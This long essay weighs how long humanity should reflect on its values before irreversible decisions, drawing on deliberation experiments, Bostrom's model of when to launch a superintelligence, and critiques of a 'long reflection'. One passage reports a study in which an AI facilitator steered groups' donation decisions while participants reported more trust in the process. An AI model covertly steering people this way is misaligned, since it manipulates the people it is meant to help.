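Opinions can stop changing because people have exhausted a question or because the same people keep hearing the same things, and the two look alike from the outside. If researchers had surveyed Pennsylvania's Quakers about slavery in 1700 and again in 1711, they might have found even less change than there was among philosophers in the PhilPapers surveys, but the Quakers had not finished thinking about the question.

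One way to tell whether stable opinions are settled is to give people something new and see whether they change their minds. In America in One Room, voters who went to Dallas to deliberate changed their views on some proposals by as much as 40 percentage points, while the opinions of a similar control group stayed almost perfectly stable over the weekend. The control group's stability reflected a weekend without new arguments or new company rather than settled opinions. The participants' later return to old views suggests that opinions depend on people's surroundings even after they have deliberated.

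The PhilPapers surveys allow a rougher test, since departments hire new people. Between 2009 and 2020, the view that some knowledge doesn't depend on experience became more popular in philosophy departments, while the philosophers who answered both surveys moved slightly away from it. Views that did better in departments than among those individuals were often more popular with younger philosophers. New members may have brought different training or assumptions, or may have followed a fashion. Either way, a profession's views can keep changing after its individual members have largely stopped changing theirs.

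People's reports that their opinion is stable are an unreliable sign that they have finished reflecting. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants whether they had held a stable opinion about the trolley problem before the experiment, and 40% of the philosophers said they had. The order of the cases affected these philosophers' judgements at least as much as those of the other philosophers.

An opinion that survives deliberate attempts to change it would be better evidence that someone has finished reflecting. Her claim to have finished is much stronger if she still holds her view after hearing the cases in a different order, arguing with the best opponents she can find, and spending a year among people who live differently. A new argument could still appear next year, but someone who only wants to avoid a mistake can accept that risk.

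If people keep changing their minds, that is also poor evidence that reflection is still useful. A philosopher whose view of the trolley problem depends on which version she heard last could keep changing her mind for a thousand years without her view improving.

These results weaken the case for a very long period in which the same people think about the same things. Most of the large changes of view in the evidence followed new information, contact with different people, or the arrival of a new generation. Information and contact can come within a weekend, but a new generation takes decades, and so do some of the experiences that change people's values. An estimate of how long reflection remains useful therefore depends heavily on how much of the missing information, contact and experience people could get sooner.

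### Reflecting faster with AI

Suppose an AI system helped people to reflect ten times as fast. With a ceiling, people could gain in ten years what would otherwise have taken a hundred, but after that the extra speed would add almost nothing. With logarithmic growth, the extra speed would always add about 33 units in the table, whether people reflected for ten years or ten thousand.

Researchers have so far tested this only over minutes. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,173 Americans to groups of three to discuss a policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their views, their assumptions and how an opponent might reason, without arguing for either side. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and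 the rest watched an unrelated video. People who used the chatbot changed their opinions after reflecting, while the others changed theirs after the group discussion, so AI brought the change forward by minutes.

The chatbot also improved the discussions, by about 0.31 standard deviations compared with the video and 0.27 compared with reflecting alone. The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed. Li and colleagues used the same language model to run the chatbot and to score the discussions, which might have favoured people who had picked up its way of talking, but they checked the scores against another model and against human judgements of 108 messages. The discussions were more respectful and better argued, which is a good sign but doesn't show that people reached better conclusions.

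Another experiment compared talking to an AI with attending a deliberative poll. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six language models. A quarter of them talked only about travel. The rest spent an average of ten minutes discussing policy proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, including America in One Room, and about 44% of this group said the conversation had changed their views. Across the 65 proposals, the group's average changes tended to go in the same direction as those in the original polls, which wasn't true of those who talked about travel.

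On this evidence, ten minutes with a chatbot changes people's opinions in some of the ways a weekend in Dallas did. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the original polls, didn't change significantly after the AI conversations. Perhaps a chatbot can present arguments quickly but can't replace meeting people who disagree. Hewitt and colleagues warn that similar changes of opinion may come about in very different ways, so the similarity doesn't prove that the people who talked to the chatbot were deliberating.

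AI could also steer people while seeming to help them. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three divided a donation budget between charities, sometimes with an AI facilitator. Participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions where the facilitator pushed the outcome in a particular direction. This is a serious problem for using Good's theorem to justify AI-assisted reflection, because the theorem requires that people be right to trust their own updating.

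People's attention also limits how much time AI can save. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that an AI mediator can summarize thousands of opinions quickly, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. One way around this would be to have simulated people deliberate instead. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tried to reproduce a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each model, it created 498 AI agents from real participants' survey answers and had them debate in groups of six. The agents didn't match the real participants' initial opinions or the way those opinions changed. Letting the agents debate didn't consistently bring them closer to the real results than having each one reason alone.

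Both the chatbot trial and the comparison with deliberative polls measured opinions within a single session, so they can't show whether the changes would last. Most of the effect of the Dallas weekend disappeared within ten months. Both studies also measured opinions about policies, and someone can change her mind about Medicaid without changing what she ultimately values. To find out whether AI could shorten a long reflection, researchers would have to follow people through years of AI-assisted reflection and test whether their values withstand new arguments and experiences.

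## What is lost while decisions wait

Another year of reflection is worthwhile only if people gain more from it than they lose. Each month of delay cost the woman with the farm $2,000. For a decision about the galaxies, the equivalent figure is the cost rate, the fraction of the value at stake that is lost for each year people postpone the decision. Estimates range from less than one part in a billion to a few percent, mainly because they include different people's losses and rest on different assumptions about what has to wait.

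### The cost in stars and galaxies

In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known estimate of the cosmic loss from delay. Stars give off energy that nobody uses, and a civilization spread among them could use it to support people. Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies to which ours belongs, contains about ten trillion stars, and that each could support ten billion people. If those people lived about a century each, more than ten trillion lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling the supercluster. If people could live as computer simulations, he put the loss at about 10^29 lives a second.

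Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favor hurrying. We would lose a small part of the future to a delay, but nearly all of it to an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects). Galaxies last for billions of years, so most of their energy would still be available even after a very long delay. He estimated that, for someone who wants as many good lives as possible, lowering the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

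Dividing one number by the other gives a cost rate. If ten million years of delay cost at most 1% of the future's value, one year costs at most

0.01 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.000000001

or one part in a billion.

Ord's estimate, based on the expansion of the universe, is lower still. Even a ship travelling at almost the speed of light could reach only galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light years, because expansion carries the others away too fast. That limit moves inwards by about one light year each year. When a sphere's radius shrinks by a tiny fraction, its volume shrinks by three times that fraction, so the reachable region loses about 3 parts in 16.5 billion of its volume a year. Ord puts the loss at roughly one part in five billion. At that rate, one percentage point of safety would be worth a delay of 50 million years.

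The small losses add up. According to *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), expansion will eventually carry away most of the matter that a civilization could have colonized, and in 100 billion years our local group of galaxies will be cut off from the rest of the supercluster. But a civilization would lose very little over any period that anyone has proposed for reflection. Waiting MacAskill's million years would forfeit 0.1% of the future at Bostrom's rate and 0.02% at Ord's.

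Both figures assume that nothing goes wrong in the meantime. Even in a reflection meant to be safe, a very small danger is enough to outweigh losses of this size. Ord guesses in *The Precipice* that asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe each century. That is about one in a million a year, a thousand times Bostrom's rate of loss. If humanity ran this risk for as long as it stayed on Earth, waiting 10,000 years would lose 1% of the future, and waiting a million years would lose about 63%. Better defences could lower the risk. Moving some people elsewhere could too, but a long reflection would postpone that.

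The cosmic figures also represent a loss only to people who care about what is lost. Bostrom counts a life in ten million years as equal to a life today and adds up all the lives. An anti-realist may want to count that way, but nothing obliges her to. If she would be content with one galaxy full of happy people, she loses nothing she cares about when distant galaxies disappear.

### Three and a half hours of a career

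MacAskill defends a long reflection by arguing that humanity may be around for billions of years, in which case spending 10,000 years on reflection is "absolutely nothing".

Ten thousand years is 0.001% of a billion years. The same share of a 40-year career, counting nights and weekends, is about three and a half hours. Nobody would say a graduate wasted her life by spending an afternoon thinking about what to do with it. Even a million years would correspond to about two weeks.

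But the share of the future spent on reflection measures only how much time humanity can spare, not how much reflection would be useful or wanted. If the future turned out to last a trillion years rather than a billion, ten million years would be proportionally only an afternoon, but people would not have a thousand times as much to think about. The time people want for a decision depends on what they are deciding. Most graduates would want more than an afternoon to choose a career, but they wouldn't need two weeks to choose a sandwich.

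The two cases also differ in whether the person who waits lives to see the result. The graduate who gives up an afternoon will have the rest of the career herself, but someone with 40 years left to live would spend all of them inside a reflection of 10,000 years. The reflection would take up the remaining years of about 250 such people in succession.

### People who are already alive

Bostrom noted in 2003 that people alive now might reasonably be in more of a hurry than his main argument suggests. If they had even a small chance of living long enough to enjoy what advanced technology would bring, a view that cared only about them would have to balance speed against safety. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out that balance by asking when launching a superintelligence would be best for existing people. Such an AI would be far more capable than any human, and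 it might cure ageing but might also kill everybody.

He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, he takes the average person to have 40 years left, roughly the difference between global life expectancy and the median age. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. A person who always faced that chance would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

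(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

so people would gain on average unless the risk was above about 97%. If a successful launch would give them only 60 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

The option to wait makes the choice less stark, because researchers might make the AI safer in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a constant fraction each year while 1 in 40 people die. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of what remains every year. The first year of waiting is worth it because it lowers the risk by five percentage points, while 2.5% of people die. After 9.4 years the risk is down to about 19%, and another year would lower it by less than two points. That would save about as many people as would die during the extra year, so there is no longer a reason to delay the launch.

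In symbols, the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk today, *m*₀ is the death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the death rate after it (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls, equal to −ln(0.9) when a tenth of it goes each year. When the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the results for many combinations, including these:

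| Risk if launched today | Best delay if the risk falls 10% a year | Best delay if it falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 6.8 months |
| 20% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 4.8 years |

Long delays are best only when the starting risk is high and safety improves at an intermediate rate. If safety improves very fast, the work is soon done, and if it hardly improves, waiting achieves little. With a starting risk of 99% that falls by only 0.1% a year, the best delay is 58 years.

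Bostrom makes the model more realistic by letting safety research speed up once people have the finished system to study, and slow down after they have solved the easier problems. He tries eight versions with different dates and speeds. In all eight, the best pause after the system is ready is at most 6.3 years, and it is usually much shorter.

The model probably overstates how much is lost in a short wait. A constant death rate of 1 in 40 gives the right average lifespan, but it puts too many of the deaths in the early years. Bostrom himself counts about 170,000 deaths a day, which is some 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the people alive. With 0.8% in the formula instead of 2.5%, the 9.4-year delay becomes about 20 years. Twenty years is too long, since today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but the result suggests that the delays in the table are somewhat short.

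### How impatience can lengthen a wait

The analysis so far gives a year of life the same weight whenever it comes. Some people may have a pure time preference, meaning they care less about a good that comes later, even if they are certain to receive it. In the basic model, this preference makes them wait longer before launching, although one would expect the opposite.

The reason is that impatience makes the distant years of a long life worth less to a person now. Without discounting, 1,400 years of life are worth 35 times as much as 40 years. If a person discounts the future by 3% a year, her long life is worth about 33 years of present life and her short one about 18, so a successful launch would less than double the value of her remaining life. Gaining centuries she barely cares about is a poor reason to risk the next few decades, so she waits until the risk is lower.

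If life after the launch would also be much better, impatience can favor launching sooner rather than later, because each year of waiting is a year without something she badly wants. The table uses a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year. Three of the figures come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the 9.2 follows from its formula.

| Life after the launch | No discounting | 3% a year |
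|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good as now | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |

In a long reflection, too, the effect of impatience will depend on what a person expects the decision to bring. An impatient person who expects a longer life of the same kind may accept more delay than a patient one, while an impatient person who expects the decision to transform her life will accept less.

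### From safety to reflection

Bostrom's model is about waiting for AI to become safer, and it doesn't include moral reflection. In it, a successful launch is equally good no matter what people have worked out about their values. So we can't infer from his single-digit delays how long people should reflect.

Some of his reasoning also applies to moral reflection. Waiting might also reduce the danger of a moral mistake about how to use such a powerful technology, and people would go on dying in the meantime. If reflection removed a tenth of the remaining danger every year, and the mistake would be as bad for people as dying, the calculation would be identical. But the evidence on how people change their minds gives no reason to expect such steady progress, and most moral mistakes would leave people alive.

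Bostrom also recommends moving fast until the system exists and pausing just before using it ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"), because he thinks researchers will learn much more from a finished system than from guessing about it in advance. Similarly, people who want to think about settling the galaxies may learn more in the decade before the first ships are ready to leave, when they know what the ships can do, than in a century of reflection that starts today.

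He also finds that it is better to respond to evidence than to fix a date. When he adds safety tests to the model, people launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. The tests lengthen the average pause from 3.9 years to about 5 in one scenario and shorten it from 6.3 years to 4.2 in another. A society could reflect in the same way, continuing as long as it kept finding serious mistakes.

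### What a count of life-years leaves out

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who credits Bostrom with much of his thinking about AI, was dismayed by the 2026 paper. In *Full speed ahead!* he objects that it counts only people alive today, although Bostrom had earlier helped to persuade many people that future generations matter enormously. He also objects that it measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He writes that if an average person were asked what chance of everyone being killed in 2030 she would accept in return for living to 1,000, she wouldn't say 95%, 20%, or even 1%, and would find the question absurd.

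His third complaint is that Bostrom never raises the subject of consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anybody builds a superintelligence, though not everyone, because requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. He also suspects a "motte-and-bailey", in which an author lets readers take away a bold conclusion and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold conclusion would be that humanity should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from certain assumptions.

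Readers made similar points when Bostrom posted the paper online, and he answered several of them. He said he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thought it might be one part of a more complicated view, and that it helps to examine the parts separately. When a critic complained that he should have been more open about the assumption, he asked how he could have made it more prominent than by putting "Existing People" in the title. He agreed that people have preferences about their children's lives, but thought that concern for grandchildren, which favours waiting, would roughly cancel out concern for elderly parents, which favours haste. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in future millennia.

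These replies justify doing the calculation, but they don't show how much weight to give it. One reader suggested a crude test of how much depends on the assumption. Suppose people would give up 10% of their life expectancy, for the sake of future generations, to wait longer for a safer launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, this fairly modest concern would roughly double their wait, from 9.4 years to about 20, and reduce the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

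The objection about preferences matters most here, because an anti-realist can base the length only on people's wishes. Many people may not want to live for 1,400 years. If we put 60 years into the formula instead, the wait again comes to about 20 years. Many people are also more cautious than someone who simply adds up expected years, and Bostrom allows for that. With a typical estimate of how much less people value each extra year when they already expect many, the 6.7-year wait in the earlier table becomes 8.4 years. None of these changes brings the wait near a century by itself. But Häggström's imagined respondent rejects the gamble rather than asking for a longer wait, and a model that turns every objection into a few more years can't represent that. Her answer is only his guess, though, and people who were dying might answer differently.

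Another reader found a problem in a footnote, where Bostrom says the risk can also stand for the share of people who would die. On that reading, under the basic model, it would be better to kill 97% of humanity to give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years each, because the average would be 42 years per person instead of 40. Almost everyone would refuse. So even people who cared only about the lives of those now living would need to know how the losses from waiting, or from not waiting, would be distributed among them.

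### Keeping the whole world waiting

Enforcing a waiting period also has a downside. In objecting to the long reflection, Hanson observes that irreversible change is ordinary. Many small choices, made by people who influence each other and want similar things, add up over a few decades to changes that could be undone only with enormous effort. Nobody decided that the world should depend on cars, for example, but reversing that dependence now would be a vast undertaking. Preventing such changes for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. Hanson thinks such coordination would deserve the name "world government".

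He also worries that the period might never end. People would grow up in a world that did little but discuss values, and many would come to think of this as the proper way to live. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

Bostrom describes two ways a pause in AI development could be extended endlessly. A society could keep postponing a frightening decision each time the date came round, as a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water may keep putting it off for another minute. Delay could also continue without any weakness of will. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, a delay of a few decades may always suit them, and by the time those decades have passed, a new group like them will be in charge. He thinks competition between countries or companies would probably prevent endless delay unless one actor controlled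 the decision. He also includes a slide towards totalitarianism among the dangers of enforcing a pause.

If a permanent standstill would forfeit almost everything the future could have held, a 1% chance of one is an expected loss of about 1% of the future. At Bostrom's 2003 rate, a 10,000-year wait would lose 0.001% of the future in lost stars, so the danger of getting stuck would be about a thousand times as serious. That danger also bears on how long the reflection should last, because many people could still remember why it started if it ended after 50 years, but after a thousand years nobody would have known anything else.

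Some of Hanson's critics answer that long periods without much change are nothing new. For most of human history people lived much as their grandparents had, and many political movements today want to slow change down. This makes a standstill easier to imagine, but it also supports Hanson's fear that people would get used to one. A better answer, close to MichaelA's, is that only changes that are irreversible even in principle have to wait. Hanson replies that what counts as irreversible depends on how much cost and coordination one is willing to consider, and that with enough of both, perhaps nothing short of extinction is irreversible. Sending ships to other galaxies is still a fairly clear case, since nobody could call them back.

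Others argue that the harms of a world government may be worth accepting if the likely result of not reflecting is extinction, or a future that almost nobody would have chosen. This dispute is partly about values. Hanson, who has written a book about a society of human minds copied into computers, said in the same discussion that such a world would probably contain more of what he values than ours does. He would prefer it, even without constraints, to a reflection that never ended. Someone who finds that world horrifying has more to gain from waiting than he does.

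### Thinking while standing still

Larks, who writes on the EA Forum, argues that a halt to physical progress could make people worse at moral thinking. In the past, people suffered for their bad ideas. A tribe with sufficiently foolish beliefs could no longer hunt, a badly run army lost, and a business that misunderstood its customers went bankrupt. Without war, growth or the settlement of new places, ideas would spread because they were fun to believe, made people look good, or gave a group something to demand. Larks gives the example of Japan, which isolated itself under the sakoku policy and, as far as Larks knows, didn't use the peace to produce any great advance.

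A world without growth would also be close to zero-sum, since people could get richer mainly by taking from others. They would use moral arguments to show that they deserved more, having settled on that conclusion in advance. MacAskill hopes that fairly free migration would provide a check, since people tend to move to societies that treat them well. Larks points out that MacAskill would also stop any one country from becoming too populous, which could mean closing the most attractive countries to newcomers.

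Larks argues that practical work trains habits that are useful in ethics too, such as following a chain of reasoning and admitting a mistake. This answers the objection that war and commerce teach people how to win and how to make money, not how to be good. That seems right, but commerce worked against moral learning in the Quakers' long argument about slavery. The members who profited from slavery had a reason not to listen, and the market would not have shown them that they were wrong.

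For an anti-realist, Larks's argument is about how much deliberation helps as well as what is lost during it. If people reason worse in a static world, each year of waiting there corrects fewer mistakes, and the last centuries of a long reflection might even undo the progress made in the first.

The loss depends on how much activity has to stop during the reflection. Larks admits that the proposal may not strictly prohibit economic growth, and a ban on leaving the solar system would leave plenty of room for growth at first. If humanity's energy use grew by 2% a year, it would take about 1,500 years to reach the Sun's entire output. A reflection of a few centuries could therefore include all the engineering and commerce that Larks wants, but one of 10,000 years could have little growth for most of its length. Larks would prefer people to reflect while expanding into space. That would keep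 them in touch with reality, but it would give up the protection against irreversible mistakes that was the reason for waiting.

### Choosing what to postpone

Reflection causes these losses only when it delays something else, and their size depends on what is delayed. A woman can think about her values every evening for 40 years without delaying anything. People now alive would lose very little if humanity postponed only the settlement of other galaxies, since none of them expects to make the journey, but many of them would die if it also postponed a treatment for ageing.

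| What waits | Who loses | Rough cost of the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Settling other galaxies | People who would have lived there | At most one part in a billion of the future |
| Settling other galaxies | People alive now | Close to nothing |
| A treatment that ends ageing | People alive now | Up to 0.8% of them die, or 2.5% in Bostrom's model |
| All major change | Everyone | Unknown, but it includes some chance of never starting again |

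Some delays would also be harder to enforce than others. In the discussion of Hanson's objection, one reader doubted that any society would pay for Alzheimer's research and then forbid treatments that let people live past 120 while philosophers spent millennia deciding whether a world of ageless people was desirable. Too many people would want the treatments for themselves. The same reader thought it might be possible to delay a technology that was very expensive and did nobody much good in the near future, which is true of intergalactic ships.

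Superintelligence is the difficult case, because the same system might cure diseases and make irreversible decisions about the galaxies. If nobody can get the cures without handing over the decisions, people whom the cures could have saved will die during each year of moral reflection. Separating the two would greatly reduce this loss of life. Bostrom grants that medical breakthroughs could come from more limited AI or from ordinary research, though critics complained that he never estimated how likely this is. He says that if people could be confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for a safer superintelligence with less risk of dying than they now face in ten.

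In one of his scenarios where AI starts with an 80% chance of killing everyone, the best pause is 6.3 years at today's death rates. It rises to 18 years if medicine first lowers everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, even for people who discount the future by 3% a year. At that death rate, nearly half the people who began a thousand-year reflection would live to see it end.

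## How impatient people are and whether their impatience counts

A man with a pure time preference cares less about a month's holiday in ten years than about one this summer, even if he is certain to get the later one and will enjoy it just as much. An anti-realist has to decide whether this preference should shorten the period of reflection. It could do so far more than the slow loss of stars and galaxies.

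### Impatience and the risk of dying first

Many choices that look impatient have another explanation, such as the risk of dying before a later benefit arrives. A woman with a 2.5% chance of dying each year has about a 78% chance of being alive in ten years, so a holiday then is worth about 78% as much to her as one now. A man with no risk of dying who discounts later benefits by 3% a year, simply because they come later, values the later holiday at 74% of the present one. The two would make nearly the same choices, but only the man has a pure time preference. Counting the people who die during a delay already accounts for the woman's reason for hurrying, so treating it as impatience too would count those deaths twice.

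Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, draws two more distinctions. The first is between caring less about a later event because one will enjoy it less, as when a person expects to be deaf by the time of a concert, and caring less about the same amount of enjoyment because it comes later. The second is between discounting one's own later well-being and discounting that of other people who will be alive later. Someone who is patient about her own life might still care little about strangers born in 500 years, and the decision about the galaxies mostly affects such strangers.

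If a person discounts at an annual rate *ρ*, a benefit *t* years away is worth 1/(1 + *ρ*)^*t* of what it would be worth to her today.

| Rate of pure time preference | 10 years away | 100 years away | 1,000 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 91% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 3% | 74% | 5% | One part in 7 trillion |

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit worth $110 trillion, about what the world produces in a year, would count for about as much as $16 today if it came in a thousand years. Even a rate of 0.1%, which hardly matters over a century, would reduce a benefit to about 1/22,000 of its value after MacAskill's 10,000 years.

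However far away a benefit is, putting it off for another year makes it worth about 3% less to someone who discounts at 3%. Her impatience therefore adds about 3% a year to her cost rate, which is some 30 million times Bostrom's 2003 figure for lost stars. But she also has little reason to care how the decision turns out. Ships would take millions of years to reach other galaxies, and at 3% neither a triumph nor a disaster there would matter to her. She would want the decision made soon without minding much what it was. (When the benefits are close, discounting can even lengthen a wait, as in Bostrom's model of when to launch a superintelligence.)

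### One life now or 44 in a century

The best-known evidence on how people value lives saved in the future comes from three American telephone surveys in 1990 and 1991. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, asked people to choose between two pollution programs that cost the same. One would save 100 lives now, and the other would save, say, 200 lives in 25 years. By varying the numbers and the delay, they could find the point at which respondents split evenly between the two programs.

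At that point, one life now was worth 2.3 lives in five years, 6 lives in 25 years, or about 44 lives in a century. These ratios imply annual discount rates of about 17%, 7% and just under 4%. But 47% of people preferred saving 100 people now to saving 7,000 in a hundred years, and about 10% chose the later program even when it saved fewer people.

People's reasons for their choices suggest that these rates measure more than pure time preference. In the Washington area, where the delays were 25 to 100 years, interviewers asked those who always chose the present program to explain why. About 31% said that technological progress would help to save people in the future, 15% said that the future was uncertain, and 6.5% thought the life saved might be their own or a relative's. The 32% who said that people should live day by day came closest to expressing pure time preference. Resources for the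 Future's *Discounting human lives*, an account of the surveys by two of the researchers, suggests that some people who mentioned technology may have rejected the choice they were given, because they expected somebody to save the later victims anyway.

Answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, Frederick (2003) gave 401 people different versions of the question and got widely varying results, because each version brought some considerations to mind and kept others out. Many versions showed no preference for the present generation. If people discounted future lives at a fixed rate, rewording the question should not make the discount disappear. The 44-to-1 figure is therefore weak evidence that people want humanity to hurry.

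### Impatience as a mistake in arithmetic

The rates fall from 17% over five years to under 4% over a century. Economists find the same pattern in choices about money, where people seem very impatient about short delays and much less so about long ones. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) tested whether this pattern reflects what people want or how hard such choices are to work out.

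They gave 500 people two matching sets of questions. One set asked how much a later payment, such as $50 in 12 months, was worth to them now. The other asked how much they valued an immediate payment of $50 reduced by 4% 12 times, which leaves about $31. Impatience could not affect the value of this payment because nobody had to wait for it. People still valued it too low when it shrank a few times and much too high when it shrank many times, such as 84 times, which leaves about $1.60. People's apparent annual impatience fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year of delay in the questions about waiting, and by 4.8 points, or 86% as much, in the questions about shrinking.

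Enke and colleagues asked another 645 people how sure they were of their choices, and repeated some of the questions. As delays grew longer, people's impatience fell only about a tenth as steeply when they were certain and consistent as when they were not. The pattern also appeared when 500 people chose between real food-delivery vouchers, each usable for only a week.

In these experiments, people who were sure of their choices still discounted later payments, though at a nearly constant rate, so the results don't show that people would be patient if they were better at arithmetic. The experiments do make it risky to treat a high discount rate over a short delay as evidence of what people want. It is also risky to treat a low rate over a long delay that way, because people overvalued the payments that shrank many times.

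Extending the life-saving surveys to a thousand years also gives a figure too uncertain for planning a long reflection. If the number of future lives worth one life today grew 44-fold every century, it would reach about 27 quadrillion. But between 25 and 100 years, a delay four times as long multiplied the number by only about seven. If each fourfold increase in the delay kept having that effect, the number would reach only about 1,200.

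### How long people want to live

It is easier to ask people how long they want to live. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked about 2,000 American adults whether they would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120. Of these, 56% said no and 38% said yes, although about two-thirds thought most other people would want the treatments. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years.

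Wanting to live to 90 isn't a form of impatience, since a person can be content for the best things to come late in those 90 years. But it does mean she can't also want to spend two centuries working out her values herself, though she might want humanity to spend that long. She also has less to lose from a delay to a cure for ageing than the average person in Bostrom's model. She might want to live longer if she were guaranteed good health, because many people picture a very long life as decades of frailty.

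### Expecting to stay the same

People who think their values have already settled will see little point in reflecting further. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argue that people of all ages wrongly think their values have settled. They surveyed more than 19,000 adults, mostly recruited through the website of a French television show. Some recalled what they had been like ten years earlier, and others predicted what they would be like in ten years. The researchers compared, for example, the changes that 30-year-olds expected with those that 40-year-olds remembered.

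At every age, people expected to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older said they had changed over the past ten. This was true of personality, of preferences such as favourite food, and, in a sample of 2,717 people, of how important they considered ten basic values such as security and success. In a smaller study, people offered to pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 for a concert next week by the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

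The main weakness of the design is that older people may exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this for personality against a separate survey that had questioned the same Americans twice, about nine years apart. On a measure of agreement between two sets of ratings, where 1 means no change, the score was 0.52 for the Americans' actual change, 0.51 for the change that people in the new study remembered, and 0.65 for the change they predicted. People therefore seemed to remember change fairly accurately but to predict too little of it. However, the two surveys used different personality tests, and there was no such check for values.

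Jarrett (2013) raises another problem in *“The end of history illusion” illusion*. A woman may be sure that she will change without knowing whether she will become more outgoing or more shy. Her best guess on a questionnaire is then her present score, which looks like a prediction of no change. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to address this by asking 1,163 people directly how much they had changed or would change "as a person", and got the same result, but Jarrett thinks this only partly solves the problem. He also doubts the concert comparison, because people know what their old favourite band has recorded since and may already have seen it several times.

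Later researchers followed the same people over time and still disagreed. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, used three surveys, about nine years apart, in which 2,390 Americans rated their lives from 0 to 10. Most had predicted their later satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, replied that averages can hide changes in individuals because rises and falls cancel out. They looked at the size of the changes, ignoring direction, and found that people had expected too little change.

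Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, repeated that analysis and got much the same result. People expected their rating to move by 0.82 points on average, and it moved by 0.97. But only 36% had expected too little change, while 38% were accurate and 26% had expected too much. The two sides therefore largely agree on the numbers. The average error was modest, and most people didn't underestimate the change. Life satisfaction also isn't the same as values, since a man can become much happier after a divorce without changing his mind about what matters to him.

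The best test that includes values covers only young adults over short periods. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 American students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. On average, participants underestimated how much their personality and values would change, mainly because they didn't expect to get worse. In the first group, those whose personality ratings fell had predicted a rise of about 4 points on a 100-point scale but dropped 12. Those whose ratings improved had predicted a rise of 8 points and gained 13.

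Some of the measured change may just be noise. People's self-ratings vary a little from day to day, but they have less chance to vary when someone rates herself and predicts her future rating in the same sitting. Molouki and colleagues found that scores taken two weeks apart correlated at about 0.80 on the short personality questionnaire and 0.92 on the longer one. The longer questionnaire was also the only measure that didn't show the general pattern, as one would expect if noise explained part of the illusion. The size of the illusion may also vary between countries. According to The Psychologist, Haas and Omura found cultural differences when they compared Japanese and American adults.

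If the illusion is real, it could make people ask for too little reflection. If the woman with the farm underestimates how much her views can still change, she will undervalue another month of thinking and may sell too early. People deciding about the galaxies could make the same mistake, and could make it again after a thousand years, since feeling finished seems to be common at every age.

But a change in her values isn't necessarily a correction, and she might change just as much by getting on with her life as by waiting. If she overlooks the ways she could get worse, as the students did, she may expect too much from a long reflection. The illusion is therefore a better argument for keeping decisions reversible than for any particular length of reflection.

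### Whether impatience should count

Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible" and comes from "weakness of the imagination". In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a man who carelessly shoots an arrow into a distant wood and wounds a stranger can't excuse himself by saying the stranger was far away. Parfit thought it was no better an excuse that a victim would live far in the future.

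Parfit was less strict about a person's concern for her own future. He thought she might reasonably care less about her later self if few memories, plans or character traits connected the two. This discount depends on how much she changes, not how many years pass. *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity* describes an empirical study meant to estimate how much discounting this view could justify. If people change more than they expect, they have more reason to discount in this way than they realize.

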